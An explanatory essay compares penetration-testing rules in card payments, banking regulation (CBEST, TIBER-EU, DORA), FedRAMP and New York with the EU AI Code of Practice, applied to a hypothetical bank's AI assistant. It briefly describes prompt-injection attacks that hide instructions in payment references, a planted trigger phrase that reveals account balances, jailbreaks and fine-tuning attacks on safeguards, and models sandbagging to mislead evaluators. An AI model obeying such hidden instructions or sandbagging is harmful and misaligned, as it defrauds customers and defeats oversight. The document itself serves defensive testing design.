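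| What happens to findings | Fix and rescan until the result is a pass | Correct exploitable weaknesses and retest |
| Pass mark | Nothing at CVSS 4.0 or higher, and no automatic failures | None |

The scan can have a numeric pass mark because it compares a company's systems with public catalogues of known flaws. Most of those flaws have a standard score, so in principle two good scanners should report the same problems in the same system, and a pass should mean the same thing at any company.

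A penetration tester also finds weaknesses that exist in only one place. An error message on a shop's website might reveal part of a password, and the shop's staff might use the same password for the database. No catalogue lists that combination. The Council acknowledged in 2015 that a flaw specific to one environment may have no standard score. Testing companies can invent their own scores, so two companies may score the same flaw differently.

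Version 4.0 of the standard lets companies meet many requirements by their own means if they achieve the stated objective. This option covers the penetration testing methodology but not the quarterly external scan.

### What researchers found when they planted flaws

A pass mark is useful only if the measurement behind it is sound. In *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry*, Rahaman, Wang and Yao (2020) tested whether it was by building an online shop with 35 deliberate flaws and paying commercial services to certify it. The shop ran on real e-commerce software with a dummy payment system. A scanner could in principle detect 29 of the flaws from outside, and the card industry's rules required merchants to fix 26 of those.

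The researchers tested six scanning services, four of them approved by the Council. Each service first scanned the shop with all its flaws in place. The researchers then fixed only what that service demanded, ordered another scan and repeated this until the shop passed. They then counted the flaws that remained in the certified shop.

All six services certified a shop that still had serious flaws. The best one detected 21 of the 29 detectable flaws, and the other approved services detected 16 or 17. Shops certified by the approved services still had between 7 and 18 of these flaws. The rules required the merchant to fix all seven that remained in the best case.

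The services missed some flaws and did not always require fixes for those they found. None of the six noticed that the shop sent login details over an unencrypted connection, and none found either of the two places where an attacker could type database commands into a login form, a flaw that scores 9.8 out of 10 for severity. All six noticed that the shop's database was open to the internet, which should have meant an automatic failure, but only two made the researchers fix it.

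The number of requests a service sent was a poor guide to its quality. The approved service that sent the fewest, about 24,000, found 16 flaws, while another sent about 147,000 and found 17. The best service sent about 64,000. Price was not a reliable guide either. A service that cost $495 a year used the same scanning system as one that cost $2,995 and had the same results. These figures are a reason for caution when an AI test report cites 100,000 attack prompts as evidence of thorough testing.

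Rahaman and colleagues then examined 1,203 live websites that accepted card payments. They could not attack real shops, so they ran 17 checks that would not disrupt the sites. Of the sites, 94 per cent had at least one violation, and 86 per cent had at least one that should have prevented certification.

The 86 per cent figure needs some care because the researchers calculated the severity scores themselves and assumed that the live sites had passed their scans. They assumed this because banks require it, but they did not see the certificates. The most common serious violation, found on 63 per cent of the sites, was loading a script from elsewhere without checking that nobody had altered it. Only one of the six services had flagged this flaw in the test shop. Other results are harder to dispute, such as the 14 per cent of sites that did not redirect visitors to an encrypted connection and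 the 5 per cent that had a database port open to the internet.

The most likely explanation for lenient scanners is commercial. Merchants choose and pay the scanning company, so a strict company may lose customers to a more lenient one. The Council requires vendors to pass a trial on a test system before it approves them, and it told the researchers that it keeps changing those systems to stop vendors from gaming them. It also warns or removes vendors after customers complain, but merchants have little reason to complain about a scan that was too easy to pass.

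The other checks do not make up for weak scans. Most merchants are too small to need an on-site audit, so they rely on scans and a questionnaire they fill in themselves. Rahaman and colleagues found that a scanner could verify the answers to only 31 of the 340 questions in the most comprehensive questionnaire.

The study shows that a precise pass mark guarantees little when the company being tested chooses the tool used to measure it. The study covered scans, not penetration tests, so it does not show whether the rules in Requirement 11.4 produce good tests.

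### Verizon's figures and the Target breach

The available figures on penetration testing come mostly from Verizon, which sells compliance assessments and publishes regular reports on the results. Computing Security (2014), a trade magazine, quoted Verizon's finding that companies complied with Requirement 11 least. Only 23.8 per cent met all of its controls between 2011 and 2013. According to Verizon's next report, testing was the only area of the standard in which compliance fell over the previous year, a finding the Council noted when it published its 2015 guidance.

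These figures show that companies found regular testing hard to keep up. They don't show how many failed on penetration tests in particular, because Requirement 11 also covers scans, wireless networks and intrusion detection. They also measure only whether companies met the requirement, so a company with a shallow but properly documented test could be among the 23.8 per cent that did.

Meeting the standard did not reliably keep attackers out. In 2013 thieves stole the details of 40 million payment cards from the American retailer Target. Rahaman and colleagues note that the company had been marked as compliant, and they attribute the leak to insecure practices inside its networks. The thieves got in with a login stolen from a refrigeration contractor and worked their way to the tills. A penetration test of the boundary around the card systems, of the kind version 3.0 was about to introduce,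 might have revealed that route.

Defenders of the standard reply that a certificate describes a company on the day of the assessment. The Council had made the same argument a few months before the Target breach, when it referred to breached organisations that had once been compliant "but did not maintain that status". The argument has some merit, because a company can pass in September and open a hole in its firewall in October.

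But the defence can also protect the standard from any criticism. If every breach proves that the company lapsed, no breach can count as evidence that the standard is too weak. Target's certification was only about two months old when the thieves got in. To use the defence honestly, someone would have to show that the company had been secure before and what changed after the assessment. The rule that companies must test again after significant changes helps, because it creates a record of what changed and when.

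### What carries over to AI

The most useful lesson from the card standard is that a testing rule has to name the easier substitute and exclude it. The Council defined a penetration test in 2008, but had to add in 2015 that running a tool was not enough, and later that trying out a scanner's findings was not enough either. A contract or regulation on AI could include such exclusions from the start, stating that neither sending a fixed list of prompts to a model nor rewording those prompts counts as adversarial testing on its own.

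Splitting the work between two tests, as the card standard does, also makes sense for AI. A cheap automated check with a pass mark can serve as the minimum. Alongside it, skilled people can carry out an open-ended attack that has no pass mark but follows strict rules on method. The risk is that companies will treat passing the automated check as their whole duty.

Planting flaws is also worth copying. Before its testers arrive, the bank could hide ten known weaknesses in a test version of the assistant, such as an instruction to reveal account balances to anyone who uses a certain phrase. If the testers find only two of the ten, the bank should not be very reassured by a report that lists few other weaknesses.

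The card industry's numerical pass mark is much harder to transfer to language models, because it depends on catalogued flaws. A flaw found in one version of a program is present in every copy of that version. An update fixes it, and a rescan confirms the repair. Language models have no such catalogue with agreed scores and fixes. A prompt that extracts a stranger's balance once may fail on the next attempt, because models usually generate text partly at random, and a slightly different prompt may then succeed. Public collections of attack prompts are static tests with the same limits as China's question banks.

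This also affects retesting. The bank would learn very little from repeating the one prompt that worked. It should try many variations of the attack, and also repeat tests that the assistant passed before, because retraining a model to fix one behaviour can change others. A shop decides when to upgrade its own web server, but a supplier can change a model without telling the bank, so the bank may not know when a retest is due. Its contract should require the supplier to give notice of changes.

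AI models also lack a clear boundary. A firewall can block all traffic between the tills and the office computers, but a language model receives the bank's instructions, the customer's request and the text of past payments as one stream. Nothing inside the model reliably separates an instruction from a payment reference that only looks like one.

The bank can still build a boundary around the model. The transfer tool could refuse any payment from an account the logged-in customer does not own, and could ask the customer to confirm each new recipient on a separate screen. These checks are ordinary software, so testers can attack them much as they would attack the boundary around a card database. They should assume an attacker has already manipulated the model, send the tool the most harmful commands they can think of, and see whether any money moves.

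## How banking and government regimes define a penetration test

Under the card standard, testers check whether an attacker can get through the boundary around card data. Central banks worry more broadly about whether a capable group with months to prepare could halt payments or empty accounts, and whether anyone at the firm would notice in time. To find out, they use threat-led penetration testing (TLPT), which is red teaming despite its name. Testers covertly attack a firm's live systems, imitating the criminals or state hackers most likely to target it.

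FedRAMP, the US government's security programme for cloud services, specifies which attack paths testers must try. New York's cybersecurity rule for financial firms requires a yearly test but leaves most of the method to the firm.

### From the Bank of England to EU law

The Bank of England introduced its scheme, CBEST, in 2014. According to Vigilance Security Magazine's *Bank of England works with CREST to deliver cyber security framework*, it was the first initiative of its type led by a central bank. The European Central Bank published TIBER-EU in 2018 as a common framework that national authorities could choose to adopt.

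The EU then made such tests compulsory for selected firms through the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025), a technical standard that follows TIBER-EU closely, sets out the details. A firm may keep using TIBER-EU wherever it is consistent with DORA.

CBEST tests have no fixed interval. According to the Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments*, a test takes place when the regulator requests one as part of its supervision, when a firm asks for one and the regulator agrees, or after an incident. Article 26 of DORA, as reproduced in Springlex's *Advanced testing of ICT tools, systems and processes based on TLPT* (2022), requires a test at least every three years, although the authority may ask a particular firm to test more or less often.

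The hypothetical bank would normally have to take part if regulators had designated it or its group as systemically important. After assessing the bank's risks and its effect on the financial system, the authority could excuse it. The authority could also select a bank without that designation on the same grounds.

### Scope and secrecy

Under DORA, the authority starts the process by notifying the firm. The firm then has three months to submit a project plan and six months to submit a scope document. That document must list every critical or important function, such as payments, and give a reason for each one the firm wants to leave out. The firm's board approves the document before the authority does.

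The document also proposes "flags", the targets the testers will try to reach. For the bank's assistant, a flag could be a transfer out of a dummy account without its owner's consent.

Only a small control team inside the firm knows about the test. The defenders, known as the blue team, do not, because staff who expect an attack are more alert than usual. Everyone involved uses a code name for the test where possible.

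The authority appoints its own test managers, who follow the work from start to finish. The European Commission strongly encourages authorities not to let these managers supervise the same firm during the test. A firm has less reason to hide a weakness from an official who is not also deciding whether to penalise it.

### Intelligence and scenarios

A threat intelligence company then studies the firm as an attacker would. It looks for leaked passwords, web addresses that could pass for the firm's own, vulnerable software and revealing posts by employees. It also describes the groups most likely to attack and how they usually work. This stage typically takes about four weeks in TIBER-EU tests. The company must come from outside the firm, even when the firm uses its own testers.

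The company turns its research into attack scenarios, and the control team's leader selects at least three. The intelligence report must include one scenario that disrupts a service, one that corrupts data and one that exposes confidential information. In the bank's data corruption scenario, a fraud ring might hide instructions in payment references to make the assistant send money to the wrong account.

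Scenarios based on known attackers can miss the most dangerous way to attack a new technology, because criminals may not have used it yet. The EU standard partly addresses this by allowing one of the chosen scenarios to rest on a possible future threat instead of current intelligence. The bank could use that scenario to test an attack on the assistant that no known group has tried.

### At least twelve weeks of attack

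Once the authority has approved the test plan, the testers attack the live systems for at least 12 weeks, or longer if the size and complexity of the test require it. The European Commission based this legal minimum on experience from years of voluntary tests under TIBER-EU, and AI regulators don't yet have a comparable record.

The UK sets no fixed minimum length for a test. The Bank of England's *CBEST Implementation Guide* gives an indicative length of about 14 weeks for the penetration testing phase, including planning and review, and warns firms not to let the timetable limit the test.

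Testers can't spend months on a single obstacle, as real attackers can. If the testers get stuck, the control team may give them a "leg-up", such as a password or access to an internal network, so that they can test the next stage. The final report must list every leg-up so that readers can tell what the testers achieved unaided.

Attacking live systems makes the test realistic, but it can crash them or expose customers' data. The control team must therefore assess the risks beforehand, and its leader can suspend the test. If the test cannot continue in secret, the authority may, as a last resort, let the testers and defenders work together for a limited time, which still counts towards the 12 weeks.

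### Replay and repair

After the attack, the control team tells the defenders what happened. The testers have four weeks to write their report, which must cover the attack paths that failed as well as those that worked. The defenders write their own report, matching each step of the attack to what they detected and to the supporting log entries.

The two sides replay the attack together within ten weeks of its end. At the bank, the testers might show the payment reference they used, and the fraud team might find that its software had raised an alert that nobody read, which a list of successful prompts would not have shown. The two sides also hold a joint exercise on the weaknesses they found and, where relevant, on anything the testers could not try during the attack.

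In the UK, testers must also show how far they got in each scenario. The Bank of England says they should give an opinion on what they could have achieved with more time and resources. This would add little to the cost of any testing contract.

The EU firm then sends the authority a summary and a repair plan. For each finding, the plan must state the root cause, the proposed fix, when the fix is expected to be complete, who is responsible for it, and the risk of leaving the weakness in place. Unlike the card standard, the technical standard does not require testers to repeat the attack after each fix. DORA's general testing rules leave firms to set up their own methods of checking that they have dealt with a weakness.

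British regulators track the repairs for six to 12 months or longer, and firms must officially confirm that each one is complete. CBEST isn't a pass/fail test either, but a firm that does badly can expect questions for a long time.

### What the attestation proves

At the end, the EU authority issues an attestation confirming that the test met the requirements. Its main purpose is to let authorities in other EU countries recognise the test, so that an international bank does not have to repeat it in each country.

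The attestation must include the dates, the functions in scope, the length of the attack phase in days, whether the firm used its own testers and which documents the authority examined. It need not include how many flags the testers reached, so a bank whose testers reached every flag can receive the same attestation as one whose defenders stopped them at the first step.

An attestation also doesn't show that the testers attacked any particular system. Red teams tend to take the easiest route to a flag. If a stolen staff password lets them move money, they may never prompt the assistant. A customer or regulator who wants to know whether the assistant was attacked should ask for the scope document and the attack paths.

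### Who may carry out the attack

DORA's requirements for testers are unusually specific. An external team must have a manager with at least five years' experience of penetration testing and red teaming, and at least two other testers with two years each. Between them they must have taken part in at least five earlier assignments. Their company must supply at least five references and have insurance that covers misconduct and negligence.

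In exceptional circumstances, a firm may hire testers who do not meet these requirements if it takes and records measures to reduce the resulting risks. The authority can still block the contract if it considers the exception unjustified.

A firm may use its own staff as testers only with the authority's approval. Springlex's *Requirements for testers for the carrying out of TLPT* (2022) requires the authority to verify first that the firm has enough dedicated resources and has avoided conflicts of interest. An internal team needs a leader and at least two other members, all of whom must have worked for the firm or its group's IT provider for the previous 12 months. A team that includes both internal and external testers counts as internal.

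Firms that use internal testers must hire external testers every three tests. At one test every three years, external testers might test such a firm only once in nine years. Banks that EU law classes as significant, which the European Central Bank usually supervises directly, may use only external testers.

CBEST does not allow internal testers. Firms must hire companies accredited by the Bank of England, and each side must report the other if it manipulates the test. The Bank's examples of manipulation by firms include leaving vulnerable systems out of the scope, tipping off the defenders and pressing the testers for a positive report. An AI testing contract could copy this list almost word for word.

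### The ordinary tests that most EU firms face

Most financial firms covered by DORA will never undergo a threat-led test. AFM's *DORA update 5*, from the Dutch financial markets regulator, explains that they must still have a testing programme, although the smallest firms may take a more flexible approach. According to guidance from the Austrian regulator (FMA's *DORA*), firms should test critical systems at least once a year.

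Article 25 of DORA is vague about which tests a firm must run. It calls for "appropriate tests" and gives a long list of examples, from questionnaires and vulnerability scans to penetration tests. A penetration test is therefore one option among many, but a firm that prefers something cheaper must argue that its choice is appropriate. The FMA adds that it cannot recommend a particular standard because DORA does not name one.

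In November 2025, somebody asked the EU authorities to define "end-to-end testing", another item on DORA's list, and to recommend tools for it. The sender wanted to know "what does good look like". EIOPA (2025), the EU's insurance and pensions authority, published the question but rejected it, partly because definitions fall outside its question-and-answer process. A firm that asks what an ordinary test means may therefore get no answer, even though DORA specifies how many years of experience a red team manager needs.

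### FedRAMP's prescribed attack paths

FedRAMP assesses cloud services that US federal agencies want to use. Its 2022 guidance on penetration tests lists six attack paths, and testers must try each one or explain why it does not apply:

1. From the internet into the provider's corporate network, including by phishing its staff.
2. From the internet into the cloud service itself.
3. From a customer's account into the systems that manage the service.
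4. From one customer's account into another's.
5. From a mobile app into the service.
6. From other software installed on a customer's computer into the service.

The list, like the written method in the card standard, lets a reader with no technical training spot gaps in a report. The bank could write a similar list of paths for its assistant: from a customer's message to another customer's data, from a payment reference to the transfer tool, and from the assistant to the bank's internal systems.

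A fixed list of attack paths can go out of date, and testers may try each path only briefly. FedRAMP sets no minimum number of hours for each path. It relies partly on accredited outside assessors, who test a service before an agency first authorises it and normally every year after that.

The provider records unresolved weaknesses in a repair plan. FedRAMP has traditionally allowed 30 days to fix a high-risk weakness, 90 for a moderate one and 180 for a low one. In 2025 it began an overhaul called 20x, which relies more on automated checks, so a provider should confirm which rules apply to its route to authorisation.

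### New York's annual test

New York's rule, 23 NYCRR 500.05, applies to banks, insurers and other firms licensed by the state's financial regulator. At least once a year, they must have a "qualified internal or external party" carry out a penetration test from both inside and outside their systems' boundaries. They must also run automated scans, at a frequency based on their own risk assessment, and fix vulnerabilities in good time, prioritizing them by risk.

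The rule defines penetration testing as an attempt to defeat a system's security features, which excludes a plain scan. It does not set a minimum length, require realistic scenarios or specify the report's contents. A two-day test by a capable employee could comply.

The original 2017 rule was looser still, because a firm with effective continuous monitoring could skip the annual test. The regulator removed that option when it amended the rule in November 2023.

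New York partly offsets this vagueness by holding named people responsible. Each year a firm's most senior executive and its head of security must certify that the firm materially complied with the regulation, or acknowledge that it did not. Having to sign gives the executive a personal reason to ask what the two-day test covered. The firm must also keep the supporting records for five years.

### The regimes compared

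| | CBEST | TIBER-EU and DORA | FedRAMP (2022 guidance) | New York |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Important business services and the live systems behind them | Critical or important functions and the live systems behind them | The cloud service and routes into it | The firm's information systems |
| Method | Covert attack based on intelligence | Covert attack; DORA requires at least three scenarios | Six attack paths | From inside and outside; otherwise open |
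| Minimum effort | None fixed; about 14 weeks is typical for the testing phase | 12 weeks of attack under DORA | Every path that applies, with no minimum hours | None |
| Tester | Outside company accredited by the Bank of England | Outsiders, or approved insiders at some firms under DORA | Accredited outside assessor | Qualified insider or outsider |
| Frequency | When the regulator requests or agrees to it | At least every three years, unless the authority changes this | Before authorisation, then normally every year | At least every year |
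| Repair | Agreed plan, which the regulator tracks | Plan with a root cause and person or team responsible for each finding | Tracked plan with deadlines based on severity | In good time, with priority based on risk |
| Pass mark | None | None | None | None |

None of the regimes sets a pass mark, so they differ mainly in who must be satisfied with the work. In Britain and the EU, an official follows the test as it happens. FedRAMP relies on an accredited assessor and on the agency that decides whether to accept the remaining risk. In New York, the firm judges its own test, and the regulator may examine the records later.

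How often a regime requires tests is a poor guide to how strict it is. New York requires a test every year and DORA usually requires one every three years, but a single DORA test includes more weeks of attack than many firms would buy in three annual tests. A large bank needs both, because an annual test can catch a new mistake that could otherwise go undetected until the next DORA test.

### What the British tests found

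The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* (2025) reports 469 successful tactics across 13 assessments, or about 36 per firm. The figure shows that attackers made progress at important financial institutions, but it is not a success rate, because the report doesn't give the number of failed attempts. The count also doesn't distinguish a minor step, such as finding an employee's email address, from reaching a payment system.

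The descriptions of the weaknesses are more useful. Some firms had not installed security updates, staff kept passwords in spreadsheets, and some helpdesks made little or no effort to check who was calling. Poorly adjusted monitoring systems failed to detect early-stage attacks.

One critic quoted in Professional Security's *Bank of England on cyber defences* called CBESTs "limited point in time assessments" and argued for combining them with automated testing inside the firm. The results partly support this. A firm should not need months of expert work to find passwords in a spreadsheet, and it would get more from its red team if it looked for such problems first. But a scan would not have shown whether an attacker could use one of those passwords to reach a critical service undetected.

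The regulators also encourage firms to change testers between assessments and plan to question those that don't. A new team brings different methods and has less reason to defend the conclusions of an earlier report.

### Cost and the objection that only large firms can do this

An average CBEST project takes 9 to 12 months. A DORA test can take longer than a year if the firm uses all the time allowed for each stage.

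DORA's minimums allow only a rough estimate of the cost. If three testers worked full time for 12 weeks at a hypothetical rate of 1,500 euros a day each, the attack phase alone would cost 3 × 60 × 1,500 = 270,000 euros. The rules don't require every tester to work full time, and the estimate leaves out the intelligence company, the firm's own staff and the repairs.

Such tests arguably suit only large firms, and EU lawmakers largely agree. DORA's preamble states that only "a small percentage of financial entities" should bear the costs. *Chapter IV*, the law firm Hannes Snellman's copy of the testing rules, includes the recital that exempts the smallest firms and those under a simplified regime. Payment companies normally must run these tests only if they handled more than 150 billion euros of transactions in each of the previous two years.

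A firm's size is an imperfect measure of its risk, though. A small payment company may use the same AI model as a large bank and have fewer people monitoring it. In 2024, British regulators introduced a second scheme, STAR-FS, to extend threat-led testing to a wider range of firms.

DORA also allows several financial firms to share a test of a common supplier if including the supplier in separate tests would probably harm its service to customers outside DORA or the confidentiality of their data. The supplier then hires an external tester, and one of the firms directs the work. Banks that depend on the same AI company might be able to share a test this way, but only for critical or important functions. At least one scenario would have to include the AI company's own systems, and a single bank could not easily persuade the company to open them.

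A small firm can also use the cheaper parts of a threat-led test. It could write three scenarios, agree on the flags, spend a week attacking a copy of its assistant, and replay the attack with the people who monitor payments. This would not satisfy DORA's rules for threat-led tests, but the firm would probably learn more from it than from another scan.

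## What the EU Code of Practice and the technical standards ask for

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires adversarial testing of the most advanced models but does not specify how much. The most detailed official guidance is the Safety and Security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published on 10 July 2025. Like the EU's rules for simulated attacks on banks, the chapter covers the testers' skills, access and time. It leaves each company to decide how much risk is acceptable.

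Signing the Code is voluntary. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories, while xAI has signed only this chapter. Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai are not on the list. The drafters assumed the chapter would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. The hypothetical bank won't be one of them, but it can use the chapter to question its model supplier and can copy parts of it into its own testing contract.

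### Quick checks and full evaluations

The Code uses "model evaluation" as its general term for testing a model. It lists red teaming and other adversarial testing as example methods, alongside benchmarks and experiments that measure how much a model helps people with a dangerous task. A company may choose the methods that suit the risk, but it must include open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour. It can't leave out adversarial testing, because Article 55 requires it and the Code separately requires attacks on the model's safeguards.

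Measure 1.2 of the final text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, sets two levels of testing. Throughout a model's life, the company runs "lighter-touch" evaluations at points it chooses, for example after a certain amount of training. These may be automated and do not have to meet the standards in Appendix 3. Before the model goes on the market, the company must carry out a full assessment that meets those standards.

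The company must repeat the full assessment if something seriously undermines its reasons for accepting the risk, though it may reuse parts that are still valid. For its most capable models, it must also update its report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these companies, at least every six months. There are exceptions, for example if the model has not changed.

The card industry similarly divides its testing into frequent scans and a yearly penetration test, but it took years to state that one could not replace the other. The Code makes the distinction from the start. An automated test can still count as a full evaluation if it meets Appendix 3, so readers of a company's results should ask which level of testing produced them.

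### What makes an evaluation rigorous

Appendix 3 requires evaluations to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility.

Internal validity means that the results are "as accurate as scientifically possible in the evaluation setting". Suppose the bank's testers send the assistant 1,000 attack prompts and record no failures, but a software fault stops 400 of the prompts from arriving. Reporting no failures in 1,000 attacks would misdescribe the test itself, because only 600 prompts reached the assistant. The Code suggests precautions such as using large enough samples, keeping test questions out of the training data, reading the model's outputs closely and checking whether human graders agree.

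External validity means the results are a reasonable guide to what the model does outside the test. If all 1,000 prompts reach the model but the test accounts contain no past payments, the testers cannot learn whether an instruction hidden in a payment reference would work. The company can support its claim of external validity by documenting how the test environment differs from real use.

Reproducibility means that other people can get consistent results using the same data, methods and conditions. Independent testers might repeat the evaluation, or the company might give the AI Office its code and data.

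Achieving all three in one test is hard. A fixed list of prompts is easy to reproduce but imitates an adaptive attacker poorly. A skilled red team is more realistic, but a second team might find a different attack. The practical solution is for the red team to record every step of a successful attack, so that others can replay it even if they would not have discovered it.

### Matching the attacker's effort

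A test can also understate the danger if the testers fail to draw out the model's full capabilities. Appendix 3 therefore requires "state-of-the-art" elicitation. The company must minimise the risk that testers miss a capability or that the model deceives them, for instance by deliberately doing badly (sandbagging). To do this, the company might give the model more computing time, better prompts, extra training or software tools.

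At a minimum, the testers must "match the model elicitation capabilities of misuse actors" in the scenario the company is assessing. The amount of work therefore depends on the attacker, not on a fixed number. A few days of prompting may be enough if the scenario involves an amateur with a chat window, but the testers need custom software and many attempts if it involves a criminal group with programmers. Repeated attempts matter because an attack that works 5 per cent of the time has about a 46 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 12 independent attempts.

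The weakness of this rule is that the company writes the scenario, so it can reduce the work it has to do by imagining a less capable attacker. There is also little agreement on what good elicitation involves. The UK's AI Security Institute has called for the field to establish shared tools and norms.

The elicitation must also match the model's expected use, including the tools it will have. If a developer plans to sell a model that can operate other software, testing it only as a chatbot is not enough.

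The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) would have gone further by requiring a developer that only licensed its model to other businesses to make them test the model within systems like their own, to the same standard of rigour. Those businesses could have included the bank. The final Code has no such requirement, so the bank must decide for itself how to test the finished assistant.

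### Attacking the safeguards

Companies must also test whether their safeguards work "under adversarial pressure". The Code's two examples are jailbreaking, where an attacker writes prompts that get around the model's refusals, and fine-tuning attacks, where an attacker trains the model further to remove its safe behaviour.

The depth of this testing depends on how much the company relies on the safeguard. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a review of nine companies by a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, gives an example. Meta found that its Muse Spark model, without safeguards, met the company's own "high risk" threshold for chemical and biological threats. With safeguards, Meta rated the remaining risk "moderate or lower" and considered the model fit for release. Such a decision depends almost entirely on the safeguards, so the Code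 would call for especially thorough attacks on them.

By the same reasoning, if a filter on payment references is the only thing that stops the assistant from following a fraudster's instructions, the bank should spend much of its testing time on that filter.

### Skills, access and twenty working days

Under Appendix 3.4, evaluation teams must combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk. The Code lists three indicative qualifications:

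- a relevant PhD, recognised publications or equivalent research or engineering experience
- having designed a published evaluation method for the risk that is peer-reviewed or widely used
- three years of work in a directly relevant field, or equivalent experience if the field is new.

A lobbying paper on the previous draft, *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, objected that requirements such as a PhD favoured one kind of assessor without evidence that those assessors did better work. The objection is reasonable, since a talented attacker may have no degree. The final wording allows for assessors without one because the qualifications are only indicative and practical experience can count.

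The testers must also have adequate access to the model, including, where appropriate, its written reasoning, its internal calculations and a version with as few safeguards as possible. They need enough computing power and engineering support too, partly to spot software bugs or refusals that make the model look less capable than it is.

On evaluation time, the Code gives the example that "at least 20 business days is appropriate for most systemic risks" and evaluation methods. Those four working weeks cover designing, debugging, running and analysing an evaluation, so the attacks themselves may take much less time. EU banking rules require at least 12 weeks for the attack phase alone. Because the 20 days are only an example, a company could defend a shorter period for a simple test it has run before. It should allow more time for a new method, because the Code requires the time to suit the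 method's novelty.

Companies' own answers suggest that 20 days would have been a change for some of them. The Future of Life Institute (2025) recorded the longest continuous access that outside evaluators had before a release. For OpenAI's GPT-5 it was between two and three weeks, or at most 15 working days. For Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro it was between three and five weeks, and xAI reported more than five weeks for Grok 4. OpenAI's evaluators may still have had enough time by the Code's measure, because they could have done some of the preparation and analysis without access to the model.

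### Outside evaluators and the two exemptions

The preamble to the AI Act allows internal or external testing, but the Code requires independent external evaluators in addition to the company's own team. These evaluators must have "no financial, operational, or management dependence" on the company and must reach their conclusions free from its control. The company may not store or analyse their prompts and results without their permission.

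A company can avoid outside evaluation if it searches for qualified evaluators and fails to appoint any. It must start the search early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. The lobbying paper argued that outside evaluators were scarce and that using them should be optional. The exemption addresses the scarcity, but a company could also qualify for it by offering terms too poor to attract applicants. A regulator should therefore ask to see the terms as well as the advertisement.

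The other exemption is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences or minor gains that don't materially increase the risk. The company must not foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause harm. There must also be no known difference between the two models, including in their safeguards, that could materially increase the risk.

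This is sensible for a small, cheap version of a model that has already gone through the full process. But a model can also serve as the reference because it was on the market before the Code's publication, as long as the company knows enough about it and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. These older models are of limited use as references, since most new flagship models would outscore them. The word "known" is a more lasting problem, because capability benchmarks do not show whether safeguards have become weaker, and a company that has not attacked the new model's safeguards may not know.

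### The numbers the drafters dropped

The Code nearly contained many more figures. In the first draft, the European Commission described key performance indicators, or KPIs, as still under discussion. The second draft, published on 19 December 2024, proposed dozens of them. Several concerned the quality and amount of testing:

| Proposed indicator | Target for the highest risks | Target for lower risks |
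|---|---|---|
| Evaluations that are state of the art | 80% | 50% |
| Evaluations with high internal and external validity | 75% | 75% |
| Evaluations that have been reproduced | 50% | None |
| Engineering hours spent on elicitation, compared with the company's largest non-safety project | 75% | 33% |
| Relevant evaluations repeated every six months | 100% | 50% |

The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (March 2025) removed the indicators. The drafters warned readers not to expect any in the final version and said they had "sharpened the reporting Commitments" instead. Their general principles included avoiding unnecessary proxy metrics and making the rules hard to circumvent.

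The validity target shows why they were worried. A company with two poor evaluations of a dangerous capability could reach 75 per cent by adding six easy but valid ones, without learning anything more about the danger.

Dropping the target for engineering hours was a greater loss. Hours are also easy to inflate, but the target would have measured a company's effort on safety tests against its effort on products. A company that assigned 40 engineers to a product and two to elicitation would have had to explain the difference. The final text instead requires "adequate" staffing, which is much easier to claim.

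These indicators measured the testing, not the safety of the model, so a company could have met every target and still found that its model was dangerous.

### Each company decides what risk is acceptable

Every signatory must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It must also look for other systemic risks. For each of the four named risks, it must define measurable "systemic risk tiers" based at least partly on what the model can do. At least one tier must be one the model has not yet reached.

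The company then explains how it uses the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable. It must add a safety margin for problems such as poor elicitation, and may release the model only if it finds the risks acceptable. The Code therefore requires a signatory to set limits but does not prescribe their level.

Rapid progress is a good argument for this flexibility. According to the Future of Life Institute's 2026 index, Anthropic reported that the latest models had saturated nearly all of its "capture the flag" tests (hacking puzzles with a hidden target), meaning that the models score so highly that the tests can barely distinguish between them. If the Code had fixed a limit on such a test in 2025, the limit would already be almost useless.

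Critics reply that companies are assessing their own work. Küsters, of the Centre for European Policy, warned in *Feedback on the Third Draft of the GPAI CoP* that the Code could become a meaningless document that only legitimises what companies already do. The Future of Life Institute found in 2026 that companies' safety frameworks sometimes lacked quantitative thresholds. It also reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or withdrawn promises to pause if their models came close to dangerous limits.

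A vague limit is hard to apply, even for a company that takes it seriously. According to the same index, Anthropic found it hard to be confident whether a model had crossed its threshold for helping people produce known chemical or biological weapons. It applied stronger protections to Claude Opus 4.7 anyway. A less cautious company could have used the same uncertainty as a reason not to add them.

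The requirement for an unreached tier is also weaker than it looks, because a company whose model reaches its top tier can add another above it. The second draft would have made this harder by calling for tiers on a fixed scale that allowed comparison between companies where possible, but the final Code doesn't require a common scale.

The best remaining protection is that a company must record how and why it changed its framework and give the AI Office the new version within five business days. If the company raised a limit a week after a bad test result, the AI Office could see this from the dates. This helps only if the AI Office compares the dates and is willing to reject the company's explanation.

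METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has published a free example framework, with sample wording and placeholders, for companies that follow the Code. It should save companies time, but it also makes a complete and well-organised framework little evidence of careful thought. The AI Office will learn more from the reasons a company gives for each limit.

### What companies disclosed about elicitation

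In 2025, the Future of Life Institute compared eight companies' published information with the Code's elicitation requirements. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported relevant methods. For the other five (Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba), the comparison's entry is "Not Mentioned".

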